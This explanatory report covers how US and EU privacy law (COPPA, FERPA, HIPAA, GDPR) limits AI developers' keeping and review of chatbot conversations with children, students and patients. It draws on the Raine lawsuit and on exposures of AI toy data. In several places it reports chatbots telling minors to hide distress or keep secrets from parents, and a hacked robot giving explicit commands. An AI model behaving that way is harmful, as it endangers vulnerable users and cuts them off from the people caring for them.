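# Privacy limits on overseeing AI systems used by minors and other protected groups

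## What developers record, and why it matters for children and other protected groups

Companies that run AI chatbots usually keep records of users' conversations. Developers test their models before release, but they learn much of what they know about how the models fail later, by examining what the models wrote to real users. Privacy law limits how much of these records a company may keep and who may look at them. The limits are tightest for children, students, patients and others whose data the law treats as sensitive, and a bad reply can harm some of these people more than it would harm an ordinary adult. The main rules are COPPA (the United States statute on children's online privacy), FERPA (its counterpart for school records) and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

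### The contents of the record

The most important record is the conversation log, which stores what a user and an AI system said to each other, along with account and time data. Many services also keep users' ratings of replies and the output of classifiers, which are models that label a message or conversation, for example as showing a risk of self-harm. These labels can be quite detailed. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old sued in San Francisco after his suicide. They allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%, according to Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*.

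The makers of AI toys, which are chatbots with a speaker and a microphone, can hold much more about a child than the text of conversations. *Hacking An AI Children's Toy*, by the security researcher Joseph Thacker (2026), lists what the toy company Bondu held on each child: name and birth date, the names of family members, likes and dislikes, the goals a parent had set, and every transcript. The company's software gave the profile and past transcripts to the language model so that the toy could continue from earlier conversations. A product may therefore need logs even if no one uses them for safety monitoring.

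Some services also store what they infer about users. The maker of Eiliko, a companion robot, analyzed users' conversations and kept the resulting profiles, which included occupations, relationships and personality traits. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) quotes the profile of a 52-year-old woman, which includes the phrase "currently feels isolated". The Office of Senator Blackburn (2026) noted in a letter to Miko, another toy company, that the company's privacy policy allows it to collect data on "emotional states" and to keep biometric data for up to three years after a user's last visit.

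### What the logs are good for

In a hypothetical service, minors hold 1,000,000 conversations a month, and one kind of harmful reply, such as encouragement to hide thoughts of self-harm from a parent, occurs once in 50,000 conversations. That is a prevalence of 0.002%, or about 20 cases a month and 240 a year. Even if the underlying rate is constant and the cases are independent, the monthly count will vary by chance, falling between 12 and 29 in about 95% of months.

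At first, nobody at the company knows this failure exists. An employee who reads 1,000 conversations picked at random has about a 2% chance of finding even one example, so discovery usually starts with a complaint, a cluster of poor ratings, or a classifier built for a related problem. Staff can then search the stored text for similar replies and work out what they have in common. Once they can describe the failure, they can count the cases and learn whether there are 20 a month or 2,000.

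To investigate a single incident, the developer needs one user's history, possibly over months, because a reply that looks harmless alone may look very different after forty earlier messages. Logs also help the developer test a fix. It can run the saved conversations that led to bad replies through the revised model and read the new replies. Waiting for the monthly figure to drop is slower because the figure varies by chance (with no change at all, about one month in ten would show 14 cases or fewer).

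This section concerns misbehaviour, meaning output or action by an AI system that its developer's own rules forbid. Misuse is something the user does, such as asking for help with a fraud. One conversation can contain both, as when a user disguises a forbidden request as fiction and the model complies against its rules. The distinction matters in the Raine case. Malik reported in *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* that OpenAI argued the boy had misused the chatbot and violated its terms of service. His parents blame the chatbot's replies. Anyone deciding between these accounts needs both the user's messages and the model's replies, so a developer that wants to monitor only its model ends up reading its users' messages as well.

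### Four levels of visibility

Visibility is how much of an AI system's use a developer can examine. For most purposes, it is enough to distinguish four degrees. The right-hand column shows how each applies to the 20 harmful replies in the invented service.

| Level | What the developer can examine | What it can learn about the 20 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | Any stored conversation, by search, sampling or human review | All 20 are in the store, but someone has to find them among a million |
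| Flagged text | Only conversations that a classifier or a user's report has picked out | The wording of the cases that the flags catch, and nothing about the others |
| Counts only | Totals and summaries over many conversations | A number, provided that somebody defined the category beforehand |
| Nothing | No record of use | Only what users, parents or outside researchers report |

Human review means a person working for the developer or its contractor reads the conversation text. Aggregate telemetry means totals and summaries reported without the conversations.

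Developers probably lose the most information when they go from keeping full text to keeping only flagged text. A classifier finds the kind of thing its makers trained it to find. If it catches 15 of the 20 cases, the developer can study those 15 but has no direct way of learning about the other five. If nobody anticipated that kind of failure, the classifier may catch none. A developer that keeps only counts also can't check the classifier, because it can't open a flagged conversation to see whether the label was right.

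A single service can record different levels of detail for different users or periods. It might keep full text for adults but only counts for users under 13, or keep everyone's text for 30 days and only counts after that. If it records less detail for children, its developer will know least about the failures that happen mainly to children. Evidence from adults will fill that gap only where the model treats adults and children the same way.

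### Whose data the law guards, and why

A protected group consists of people whose data the law guards more strictly than other people's, for reasons that differ by group. Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal wrote in their letter to Miko that children "lack the ability to understand or consent to" what a company may do with their data. Students often use a product because their school chose it, which makes it hard to refuse. Patients need to speak frankly to get proper care, and they will hold back if they expect others to read what they say. The GDPR also protects special-category data, which includes health, ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation, where exposure can lead to discrimination or worse.

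These boundaries are hard to keep in conversation. An adult who mentions a diagnosis while asking a general chatbot for a recipe has put health data into the log, outside any medical setting. Children do this too, and *Where kids' information goes in an AI world*, a Brookings guide for parents, warns that chatbots can pick up details of a child's health, interests and feelings. Age limits are also a problem, because COPPA requires parental consent before a service collects data from a child under 13, but Brookings points out that no similar federal consent requirement covers those aged 13 to 17.

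That older group uses chatbots heavily. For *How Teens Use and View AI*, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 and their parents for the Pew Research Center in September and October 2025. They found that 64% of the teenagers used chatbots and about three in ten did so daily. Of the teenagers, 57% had used them to look for information, 54% for help with schoolwork, 16% for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. Only about half of the parents thought that their teenager used chatbots at all. Among adults, 24% used chatbots daily and 51% never did, according to Pew's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026), based on a February 2026 survey.

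Another survey, by the advocacy group Common Sense Media, put teenage use higher, at nearly three in four. EPIC's *How Existing Laws Apply to AI Chatbots for Kids and Teens* (2025) cites the survey's finding that about one in three teenage users had felt uncomfortable with something in a chatbot's output. Discomfort is a loose measure, since much of what caused it may not have broken any developer's rules. Still, the finding suggests that teenagers get replies they dislike far more often than they report them to anyone. Pew's figures leave out children under 13, some of whom now talk to chatbots through toys.

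### The case for more visibility

Adam Raine, the 16-year-old at the centre of the suit against OpenAI, died in April 2025. His father told a Senate subcommittee that September how the family learned of his conversations with ChatGPT: "We only found out by chance." They had thought of it as a study tool. About a week after Adam's death, they got into his phone, expecting to find bullying or trouble on social media, and found months of chats instead. In Raine (2025), *Written Testimony*, the father recounts replies that drew Adam away from his family and discouraged him from letting them see his distress.

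This is a plaintiff's account, and OpenAI disputes the conclusion. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's answer in court that a "full reading of his chat history" shows that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death and had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both sides rely on the same chat log. Without it, the parents could not have made their allegation, OpenAI could not have offered this defence, and anyone trying to make the next model safer would have had very little evidence to use.

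The case is stronger evidence that records help investigate harm than that they help prevent it. Adam's parents, not OpenAI, discovered the chats, which were on a phone. If the alleged flag counts are correct, the company's systems marked hundreds of messages while he was alive, so the company had records but did not act on them. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported in August that OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to law enforcement, to respect users' privacy, and that it planned controls to let parents know how their teenagers used ChatGPT.

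A more general argument does not depend on how the court decides. An adult who gets an alarming reply may complain, but a child may not recognise that the reply is wrong, or may want to keep the conversation secret. Pew's figures suggest that many parents do not know their child is talking to a chatbot. In a written question in Raine (2025), *Questions for the Record*, Senator Cory Booker observed that harmful exchanges between minors and chatbots are too often "not identified until it is too late". If neither the child nor the parent will report a failure, the developer may be the only one able to notice it.

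### The case for less

In January 2026 a neighbour of Thacker's, who had ordered two Bondu toys for her children, asked him whether they were safe. Axios's *Senator presses AI toy company on child data privacy* (2026) gives the intended age range as three to nine. Thacker asked a friend to help, and within about half an hour the friend found a web page with a Google login button. Logging in with any Google account opened the company's own administration console, which contained the transcript of every conversation that any child had had with the toy. Thacker puts the number of sessions in the tens of thousands, and an incident record, OECD's *AI Toy Company Exposes 50,000 Children's Chat Logs Due to Security Flaw* (2026), puts it above 50,000. A separate flaw let the two men retrieve a child's profile by guessing an identification number.

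Bondu took the console offline ten minutes after receiving the full report, a little over two hours after the first email to its support team, and repaired the flaws by the next day. Its access logs showed no intruders other than the researchers. Before the report, Bondu was already deleting audio recordings automatically after a set period, but it kept the transcripts.

Staff for Senators Blackburn and Blumenthal recorded the network traffic of a Miko 3 robot and found that anyone could download what appeared to be all of the toy's spoken replies, covering thousands of conversations with children and perhaps tens of thousands. The files did not include the children's own words, but the replies often contained names and details of the conversation, according to Office of Senator Blumenthal's *Blumenthal & Blackburn Demand Answers from Toy Maker for Exposing Sensitive Data*. Storing only the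 model's half of a conversation may therefore not protect users. Miko took the files down after the senators wrote to the company. Other toy makers have had similar lapses.

The largest exposure of the year came in October, when the researcher Sammy Azdoufal gained access to 13 million conversations that adults and children had with 68,000 Eiliko robots, along with more than 31,000 profiles of children. TechSpot reports that Azdoufal demonstrated the database by searching for "suicide" and retrieving passages from users asking about death. A safety team would want the same search function to find users in danger. Azdoufal could also rewrite a robot's memory remotely, and in one test a reporter's toy delivered sexually explicit commands. The weak security that exposed the logs also let an outsider make the robots misbehave.

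Better passwords would help, but Thacker, who has hunted for software flaws for five or six years, expects to find vulnerabilities in nearly everything. He adds that a company's own administrators can read the data even when no outsider can. At Bondu the whole team had access because everyone shared customer support. The company's website, as Axios quotes it, promised access only to "authorized core team members who need it", which may have meant everyone in a firm that small. Senator Maggie Hassan asked Bondu in February whether it monitors chat data, and for what purposes. Ulanoff (2026) reported in *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* that by December Amazon was removing many AI toys and tightening its checks on the rest.

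A ban on safety review would not have prevented the Bondu exposure, because the company kept its transcripts at least partly to give the toy a memory. A short retention period would have made the exposure much smaller. But automatic deletion after 30 days would have left Adam Raine's parents and OpenAI with only the last month of a conversation that had lasted several months.

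## United States rules on keeping children's and students' conversations

Under COPPA, a company may keep a child's conversations with a chatbot, and have staff read them, if a parent agrees beforehand and the company deletes the text within a period it has published. Under FERPA, the school decides, and its contractors may handle student records only on its behalf. Congress passed FERPA in 1974 and COPPA in 1998, and neither law has a provision for investigating how an AI system misbehaves, so developers have to fit that work into categories written for school files and websites.

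### When COPPA applies

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces COPPA through a rule that it amended in 2025 for the first time in twelve years. The amended rule, FTC (2025), defines a child as anyone under 13. It covers a commercial service if the service is "directed to children" or if its operator has actual knowledge that it is collecting personal information from a child. Most nonprofit organisations are exempt, which matters in education because charities run some tutoring products.

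To decide whether a service is directed to children, the FTC weighs its subject matter, characters, music, advertising and audience together. The 2025 amendments added examples of evidence it may use, including marketing plans, user reviews and the ages of users on similar services. Companies objected that they cannot control what strangers write in reviews, and the FTC answered that it may sometimes give such evidence little weight. Bondu's toy is clearly directed to children, but a homework tutor for all ages is harder to classify. It may belong to the "mixed audience" category, which covers services that are directed to children but whose main audience is not children. The operator of such a service may ask every visitor's age and apply COPPA only to those who identify themselves as under 13, but it must ask before collecting personal information.

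For general chatbots, actual knowledge matters more. The FTC relied on both grounds in its case against Iconic Hearts, which runs a social networking app. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the company had promoted the app to "Gen Alpha" (people born after 2010), and more than 116,000 users had apparently reported being under 13. Parents and children had also sent complaints that mentioned the child's age.

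The operator of a general-audience service has no duty to investigate how old its users are. It may therefore keep a 12-year-old's conversations on the same terms as an adult's until it learns the child's age, and it is unclear whether a company "knows" something that a child has told only the model. This gives companies a reason not to find out. kidSAFE, an industry programme that the FTC has approved to certify compliance, warned that the cost of the new security duties would lead some small companies to "turn a blind-eye to children users". The result is odd for anyone overseeing a model. A developer may hold the fullest records on children it has not recognised as children, but then it cannot pick out their conversations to study how the model treats them. (Age checks would change that, and the FTC has said that it will not bring COPPA cases over data that general and mixed-audience services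 collect solely for such checks, on conditions that Loeb & Loeb's *Children’s Online Privacy in 2026* sets out.)

### Whether chat text is personal information

The rule lists eleven kinds of personal information. It does not name chat transcripts, but the last item covers most of them. That item is "information concerning the child or the parents of that child" that the operator collects from the child online and combines with another item on the list, such as a name, an IP address or a customer number in a cookie. A conversation log includes account data, so it becomes personal information once the child writes something about herself or her family. A conversation purely about fractions might fall outside the definition, but few operators could sort their logs that finely, so most will have to treat every child's log as covered. A recording of a child's voice is personal information even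 without other data.

A company cannot reliably avoid the rule by storing conversations without a link to the account, because children type their names, schools and street addresses into the text itself. The rule has an exception for public posts, but no equivalent for private conversations. Under that exception, an operator that takes reasonable measures to strip "all or virtually all" personal information from a post before it appears, and from its own records, does not count as having collected that information.

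It is less certain whether COPPA covers the rest of the log. The model's replies do not come from the child, but they often repeat what the child said, as Miko's exposed files did. Classifier labels are even harder to classify under the rule. The FTC concluded that COPPA does not cover inferences about a child that are based on information from other sources. A self-harm label on a child's account, however, is based on the child's own messages. The FTC's reasoning seems to make that label personal information once the company stores it with an identifier, though the agency did not address this case directly.

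### Consent, and the exceptions to it

Before collecting personal information, the operator must notify a parent and obtain verifiable consent, using a method reasonably calculated to ensure that the person consenting is the parent. Approved methods include a signed form, a card transaction, a video call with trained staff, and matching an identity document to a picture of the parent's face. The 2025 amendments added text messages with a follow-up confirmation, for operators that do not disclose the data. The notice must state what the operator will collect and how it will use it, so an operator can include that staff and software review conversations to find harmful replies. If the operator later adds a materially different use, it must ask for consent again.

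Several exceptions to consent sound as though they would cover safety monitoring without a parent's agreement. Their wording is narrower than their names.

| Exception | What the operator may collect without consent | What this offers a safety team |
|---|---|---|
| Support for internal operations | A persistent identifier, such as a device number, and no other personal information | Counts of sessions or devices, but no text |
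| Safety of a child | The names and online contact information of the child and parent | A way to reach the parent |
| Security of the service, liability, legal process, public safety | The child's name and online contact information | A way to identify an account holder |
| Voice requests | An audio file, which the operator deletes immediately after responding | Nothing once the reply is over |

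The exception for internal operations comes closest to covering oversight of chatbots. Its definition includes activities necessary to "maintain or analyze the functioning" of a service and to protect "the security or integrity of the user". Checking whether a chatbot encourages children to hide self-harm fits both phrases. But the exception applies only when the operator collects nothing beyond an identifier, so it does not cover a transcript with an account number attached. The operator also may not use the identifier to build a profile of an individual.

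The exception for a child's safety allows an operator to collect a parent's email address to warn the parent, but it does not cover the child's messages, from which the operator would normally learn of the danger. The voice exception would not have helped Bondu, because the company kept transcripts.

The consent requirement is less of an obstacle in practice than it looks, because a children's chatbot with accounts and a memory already needs a parent's consent to operate, and the company can put safety review in the same notice. It is a bigger problem for services that avoid asking parents. For example, a mixed-audience tutor might send everyone under 13 to a version without accounts or stored text, which leaves its developer with only counts to review.

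Even with a parent's consent, an operator may not make a child's participation depend on disclosing more than the activity reasonably requires. Tutoring, for example, requires the question that the child types but not the name of the child's school, even if a safety team would use it to sort incidents by place.

Parents can also review the personal information the operator has collected from their child, refuse further use of it and have it deleted. Adam Raine's parents could not have relied on this, because he was 16. For younger children, it lets parents read the conversations, and they have more reason than the developer to look closely. But deletion can destroy evidence, since the rule makes no exception for a log that a developer is studying. A parent who finds an alarming reply may well demand deletion at once and never report what the model wrote.

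### Deletion dates

Operators have had to comply with COPPA's amended retention requirements since 22 April 2026. They may keep a child's personal information only as long as is reasonably necessary for the specific purposes they collected it for, and never indefinitely. They must also publish a written policy that states those purposes, the business need for keeping the data and a timeframe for deleting it. The FTC estimated that preparing the policy would take about ten hours. The maximum civil penalty under COPPA is $53,088 per violation, according to Mondaq's *COPPA’s Amended Rule Is Now in Full Effect*.

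The FTC first proposed to forbid keeping data for any "secondary purpose". The American Civil Liberties Union asked it to make clear that internal operations were still allowed, so that the rule would not block uses that improve privacy and security. The FTC dropped the phrase and explained that an operator may keep data for several purposes, including improving the service, if its notice states each purpose, the business need for it, and when the data will be deleted. An operator can therefore list safety review as a separate purpose with its own retention period.

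Many companies asked to keep children's data indefinitely for security, to prevent fraud and abuse, or to ensure that a service suits its users' ages. The FTC refused, reasoning that a reasonable fixed period would serve any of these purposes. An operator could, for instance, keep data for a set time after the child last used the service.

A deletion deadline hinders the developer more when the failure is rarer. In the hypothetical service with 20 harmful replies a month, a 30-day store holds about 20 cases and a 90-day store about 60, and either is enough to study. If the failure is a tenth as common, the 30-day store holds two cases on average and will be empty about 14% of the time, while the 90-day store holds six on average and will be empty about 0.25% of the time.

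The rule sets no maximum retention period. In January 2025 Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, voted for the amendments but objected that they left "indefinitely" undefined. According to McDermott's *FTC issues COPPA Policy Statement*, a company might set an excessive period and still technically comply, and the FTC could reconsider the requirement. Keeping a tutoring chat for ten years would be hard to justify, but a developer could make a fair case for keeping flagged conversations for a year, because it may need them to check whether the next model repeats the failure.

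The amendments also require companies to have a written security program, put someone in charge of it, and assess risks at least once a year. Such an assessment should reveal a flaw like Bondu's open administration console. A small company's program may be simpler, but it must match the sensitivity of the data.

### Other companies, and AI training

A company that sells an AI toy or tutor often sends the child's words to another company's language model and passes back the reply. The developer of that model is best placed to correct it but has no direct relationship with the family.

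Under the amended rule, the operator needs separate parental consent before it discloses a child's personal information to a third party, unless the disclosure is "integral" to the service. The FTC treats a disclosure as integral if it is necessary to provide the product the consumer asked for. Sending a question to the model that will answer it surely qualifies. A supplier that only supports the service's internal operations, and uses the data for nothing else, does not count as a third party. The operator must still obtain written assurances that the supplier will keep the data secure, and must obtain the same assurances from a contractor whose staff read flagged conversations.

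The FTC wrote that disclosures to third parties "to train or otherwise develop artificial intelligence technologies" are not integral to a service and require separate parental consent. Many summaries omit the part about third parties. For example, Enterprise DNA's *COPPA AI Rule Takes Effect* (2026) tells businesses that they need separate consent before children's data "is used for AI training". Mondaq correctly ties the requirement to disclosure. An operator that trains its own model on transcripts it already holds does not disclose them, so it does not need the separate consent. It still needs ordinary parental consent because training is a use of the data, so its notice to parents must mention training. The transcripts also still need a deletion date.

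The words "otherwise develop" could hinder safety work. Suppose a toy maker finds that its toy has told several children to keep secrets from their parents, and it wants to send the transcripts to the developer of the model. If the developer uses the transcripts only to correct that toy, it is arguably supporting the toy maker's operations. If it adds them to the tests for its next general model, which would protect children who use other products, it is developing AI with them. The toy maker would then need separate consent from each child's parent, and it may not deny the toy to a child whose parent refuses. The toy maker could avoid this by writing new conversations that provoke the same failure but contain none of the children's words.

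Outside researchers face the same barrier. The FTC adopted the separate consent requirement despite one commenter's objection that it would hinder "independent research activity". The agency had reason to worry about the data suppliers collect through children's products. In September 2025 it announced a settlement with a Chinese maker of toy robots, which it accused of letting another company collect children's location data, according to Alston & Bird (2025). The same month it opened a study of how AI chatbots affect the mental health of children and teenagers.

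### School records under FERPA

FERPA applies to schools and education agencies that receive federal education funds. The school is responsible for complying even when a company holds the data. eCFR's *What definitions apply to these regulations?* defines an education record as one that is directly related to a student and maintained by the school or a party acting for it. Information on a computer counts as a record.

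Whether a chat log counts as an education record under FERPA depends mostly on who arranged the account. If the school supplies the tutor and the log carries the student's name or number, the company maintains an education record for the school. If the same student uses a private account for the same homework, the company acts only for itself and FERPA does not apply. A classroom tool without individual accounts may produce text that does not relate directly to any particular student. The Department of Education has planned to clarify the definition, and EDUCAUSE's *Spring 2025 Regulatory Agenda Highlights* (2025) gave January 2026 as the target for a proposal. In July, Nixon Peabody's *Higher Ed Rules to Watch* (2026) still listed FERPA among the changes on the department's agenda.

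A school normally needs written consent from a parent, or from a student who has turned 18 or attends college, before it discloses identifiable information from education records. The school-official exception lets schools use outside software without getting a signature for every product. The U.S. Department of Education extended this exception to contractors in *Family Educational Rights and Privacy* (Federal Register, 2008). Under the current regulations, available on the department's *FERPA* page, the contractor must perform a service for which the school would otherwise use employees, and the school must have "direct control" over how the contractor uses and maintains the records. The contractor may use the records only for the purpose for which the school shared them, and may not pass them on unless FERPA would allow the school to do so.

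A school cannot watch a software company's staff, so in practice its control rests on the contract. Three kinds of term decide how much the developer can learn:

- Review. A school would expect its own employees to check the work of a human tutor, so reading conversations to find harmful replies fits the exception well. If the contract promises that no person will read students' conversations, the developer has only its classifier's labels to go on.
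- Training. A clause that allows use "to provide the service" leaves less room than one that allows use "to provide and improve the service". Even the broader wording is weak support for training a general model for other customers, since no school would otherwise employ someone to do that.
- Retention. FERPA sets no general deletion date, so the contract has to. If the company deletes everything each summer, it will have no conversations from the previous year against which to test the model it installs in the autumn.

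A developer that wants to reuse conversations more freely can try to de-identify them. FERPA permits the release of records without consent after someone has removed all identifiable information and reasonably determined that nobody could identify the student, even by combining several releases. This standard is hard to meet for conversations because identifiable information includes anything that would allow "a reasonable person in the school community" to identify the student with reasonable certainty. For example, software that deletes names would miss a message about breaking a leg in Friday's final, but people at the school would know who wrote it. A district-wide count of harmful replies is much easier to release, provided that the groups counted are not tiny.

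FERPA also has an exception for emergencies. If there is an articulable and significant threat to the health or safety of a student or others, a school may disclose information from the student's record to people who need it to protect them. If a message about suicide is flagged, for example, the school could tell a hospital or the police. The exception requires a particular threat, so schools need another legal basis for monitoring software that passes every student's conversations to an outside safety team in case one is alarming.

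The definition of education records excludes treatment records of adult and college students, but only if a recognised professional or paraprofessional makes or maintains them and nobody outside the treatment sees them. A college's counselling chatbot probably does not qualify as such a professional. Even if a therapist supervises it, the exclusion would lapse once the developer's staff read the conversations to check the model's replies.

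### Where the two sets of rules meet

A child under 13 who uses a commercial product at school comes under both COPPA and FERPA. In 2024 the FTC proposed amending the COPPA rule to let schools authorise data collection in place of parents and to define "school-authorized education purpose". That autumn the Department of Education confirmed that it planned to amend its FERPA regulations, including those on disclosure to third parties without consent. The FTC did not finalise these proposals because it wanted to avoid a conflict with the department's changes. It still applies its older guidance, under which a school may consent for parents if the company uses the data for the school's educational purposes and no other commercial purpose. The department's changes were still only on its agenda in July 2026, so companies have no clear rule on whether improving a model counts as an educational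 purpose.

Suppose a 12-year-old uses a commercial maths tutor at home. She gives her age when she signs up, so the company has actual knowledge that she is under 13. The company notifies her mother that it reviews conversations for safety and deletes them 90 days after the child last uses the service, and her mother consents using a payment card. One evening the girl writes that she feels sick before tests, and the tutor advises her to skip breakfast and not to worry her mother about it.

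Suppose a 12-year-old girl uses a company's chatbot with her mother's consent. A classifier flags one of the chatbot's replies, and an employee reads that conversation and the twenty before it. The mother's consent covers both the flagging and the reading. The company may also run the conversation through a revised version of its own model to see whether the advice changes, but it needs the mother's separate agreement to send the text to its model supplier for use in training. The mother can ask to see what her daughter wrote and can have it deleted the same day. When the girl turns 13, COPPA stops covering her new conversations, but those from when she was 12 keep their deletion date.

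When her school district buys the same tutor for its pupils, the school authorises the collection and the log becomes an education record. If the tutor gives the same advice, the company can read the conversation to the extent its contract with the district allows. It reports the problem to the school, which decides whether to involve a counsellor or the parents. If the mother asks the school to see the record, the school has up to 45 days to show it to her. COPPA's ban on indefinite retention still applies to the company, but the contract may require earlier deletion. Whether the company may keep the conversation as a test for later models depends on the contract's wording and on the question the two agencies have left open.

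The same employee may review flagged replies from children's use at home and at school. For home use, she can act on a notice that her own company wrote, but for school use she depends on terms that may differ between districts. A developer with hundreds of school customers could therefore have full text from some and only counts from others.

### Teenagers and patients

The Senate passed a version of COPPA 2.0, a bill to extend the statute's protections to teenagers, by unanimous consent on 5 March 2026. According to The Washington Times (2026), it would bar companies from collecting data from 13- to 16-year-olds without the teenagers' own consent and add new limits on how much data they collect. Adam Raine would have been within this age range, but the bill would have required his consent rather than his parents'.

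The House put its version of COPPA 2.0 into a larger package, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *June 2026 Redline Comparison of the Children and Teens’ Online Privacy Protection* (2026) found that the June draft had moved closer to the Senate's text on consent and on what a company must know about a user's age. EDUCAUSE's *House Passes Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act* reports that the House passed the package on 29 June by 267 votes to 117. A Senate committee then advanced four child-safety bills of its own, and several senators called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. By early December neither version of COPPA 2.0 had become law, and both will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless the two chambers agree on a text first. Meanwhile, some states have passed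 their own chatbot laws.

For patients, the main federal law is HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act. Like FERPA, it applies to particular institutions, in this case health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, and the contractors that handle patient data for them. It covers a chatbot that a hospital provides to its patients, but usually not a general chatbot that someone asks about a rash. A hospital may use patient data without special permission for treatment, payment and its own operations, which include checking the quality of care. A developer under contract to the hospital can therefore review conversations for harmful replies if the contract allows it, but its staff should see only the minimum necessary for that review. To use the text for its own products, the developer generally needs the patient's authorisation or the hospital's permission to de-identify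 the conversations. De-identification requires either removing eighteen listed types of identifier or having an expert determine that the risk of re-identification is very small. Health information in a school's education records stays under FERPA, so the same conversation could fall under different laws depending on whether it took place with a school nurse's chatbot or a children's clinic's chatbot.

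## European rules on keeping and examining conversations

The GDPR protects the conversations of people of all ages. Unlike COPPA, it lets a company record and read a child's conversations without a parent's consent if the company can justify doing so on another legal ground. A developer that wants to look for harmful replies can rely on such a ground, but it has to justify this in writing before it starts, and a regulator may later reject the justification.

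The law applies to foreign companies that offer a service to people in the European Union. One is Luka, the San Francisco company behind Replika, a chatbot that plays the part of a friend, therapist or romantic partner. The Italian data protection authority, the Garante, investigated Luka over two years. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025) records how the company justified keeping and reusing conversations, and where those justifications were inadequate.

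### Choosing a legal basis

The GDPR lists six legal bases for using personal data. A company must choose one for each use and tell users which. Luka told the Garante that it relied on its contract with the user to run the chat, and on its legitimate interests to improve the model. A contract can justify storing messages so that the chatbot can answer them. It is a poor basis for children's data, because children may lack the capacity to make a contract. It also does not obviously cover staff reading the messages afterwards.

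Companies can use consent as a legal basis for keeping conversations, but it is awkward in practice. For online services, children can consent for themselves from age 16, or from a lower age set by their country, which cannot be below 13. Below that age, a parent must agree. Users can withdraw consent at any time, and the company generally cannot require it as a condition of using the service. A safety log based on consent would omit everyone who declined, and teenagers with something to hide from their parents may decline more often than others.

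A legal obligation is a firmer basis, but only if European or national law requires the processing. Luka's privacy policy said the company also used data where "otherwise authorized" by law, and the Garante pointed out that an authorisation is not an obligation. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, will eventually require some developers to keep logs.

Most safety review today must therefore rely on legitimate interests as its legal basis. The developer must show that it has a legitimate interest, that it needs the data to pursue it, and that the users' interests and rights do not override it. Finding replies that encourage self-harm is clearly a legitimate interest. Whether the developer needs the full conversations depends on whether counts or short extracts would be enough. When the user is a child, the GDPR gives extra weight to the user's interests and rights.

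It is unclear whether that extra weight should count for or against reviewing children's conversations, since a child has more to lose from a stranger reading her messages but also more to gain from a chatbot that somebody checks. The regulation does not specify how far a child's interest in safer replies counts in the developer's favour. Luka's impact assessment named legitimate interests without working through the three parts of the test, so the Garante had no argument to judge. The Garante left the question of which legal bases can support developing such a model to a separate investigation.

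The EU may soon make this easier. Its member governments agreed a position on changes to the GDPR on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). In *AI* (2026), the privacy campaign group noyb says the text would presume an overriding legitimate interest whenever a company processes personal data "in the context of AI". If so, neither a safety team nor a team that wanted the same conversations for commercial training would still have to show that its interests outweigh those of users. noyb opposes the change, and acknowledges that the text refers to users' right to object but considers this no real safeguard. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the governments also chose to keep the present definition of personal data. The governments still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the existing test applies for now.

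### Purpose, amount and time

A company must collect data for specified purposes and may not reuse it in a way incompatible with them. Luka's policy did not distinguish running the chat from developing the model. A developer can avoid that mistake by listing safety review as a separate purpose when users sign up. It is harder to tell, as under COPPA, where correcting a fault ends and developing a product begins. Luka's "Model Development", for example, covered both the model's performance and the filters that stop inappropriate output.

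The company must also limit the data to what is necessary for the purpose. Luka said that it developed its model using users' reactions to replies (such as "dislike" or "offensive"), their ratings of conversations, and snippets of text that gave these some context, rather than whole conversations. It then removed names, addresses, phone numbers and similar identifiers, and shuffled the snippets. This would show a safety team many bad replies but not the weeks of messages that led up to one, and the shuffling makes it hard to reconstruct a user's history. A developer that wants longer histories for serious incidents may keep them if it can explain why snippets are not enough, though how much context is enough is a matter of judgement.

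The Garante also applied this principle to children's data. Replika was meant for adults, so the company did not need any data about children, and by failing to keep them out it had collected more data than its purpose required. Banning minors in the terms of service therefore does not entitle a developer to study the minors who use the system anyway, even though their conversations may be the ones most in need of study.

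The GDPR requires companies to keep identifiable data no longer than necessary and to tell users the retention period, or at least the criteria for deciding it, but it sets no maximum period. Luka told the Garante that it kept data for "as long as it deems reasonably necessary" to give users a safe and enjoyable experience. Its policy gave neither a period nor criteria in 2023 or in the February 2024 version, so the Garante ordered Luka to correct this within thirty days. As under COPPA, a developer could probably defend keeping flagged conversations longer than ordinary ones, though under the GDPR a clear criterion may be enough instead of a fixed timeframe.

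### Sensitive details that users volunteer

Processing special-category data requires a second justification in addition to the legal basis, and legitimate interests does not qualify as one. This is the most serious legal obstacle to safety review, because conversations about self-harm, eating disorders or sexuality contain a lot of this data. A classifier's label that a user is at risk of suicide is probably health data too.

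Luka argued that it did not collect sensitive data because users shared it spontaneously, and that sharing it amounted to explicit consent. The Garante's final decision did not rule on this argument, which looks weak. A girl who types that she has stopped eating is asking for help, and her message is hard to interpret as explicit consent for a contractor to read it later.

The alternatives are narrow. A company may use sensitive data to protect someone's life, but only if that person is physically or legally unable to consent. It may act for reasons of substantial public interest, but only under a specific law. It may ask every user for explicit consent to safety review, with the gaps that consent brings. Or it may strip sensitive passages out before storage, which would remove most of the cases a self-harm team is looking for. (Changes to the AI Act this summer widened the grounds for using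 sensitive data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), but that is a different purpose.)

A developer also cannot easily confine the problem to a few conversations. The EU's highest court has held that a dataset mixing sensitive and ordinary data counts as sensitive throughout if the company cannot process the parts separately. A million chats about homework and a few hundred about depression may therefore all need the second justification unless the developer sorts them first, and the sorting is itself processing of sensitive data.

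### Assessing the risk, deleting and objecting

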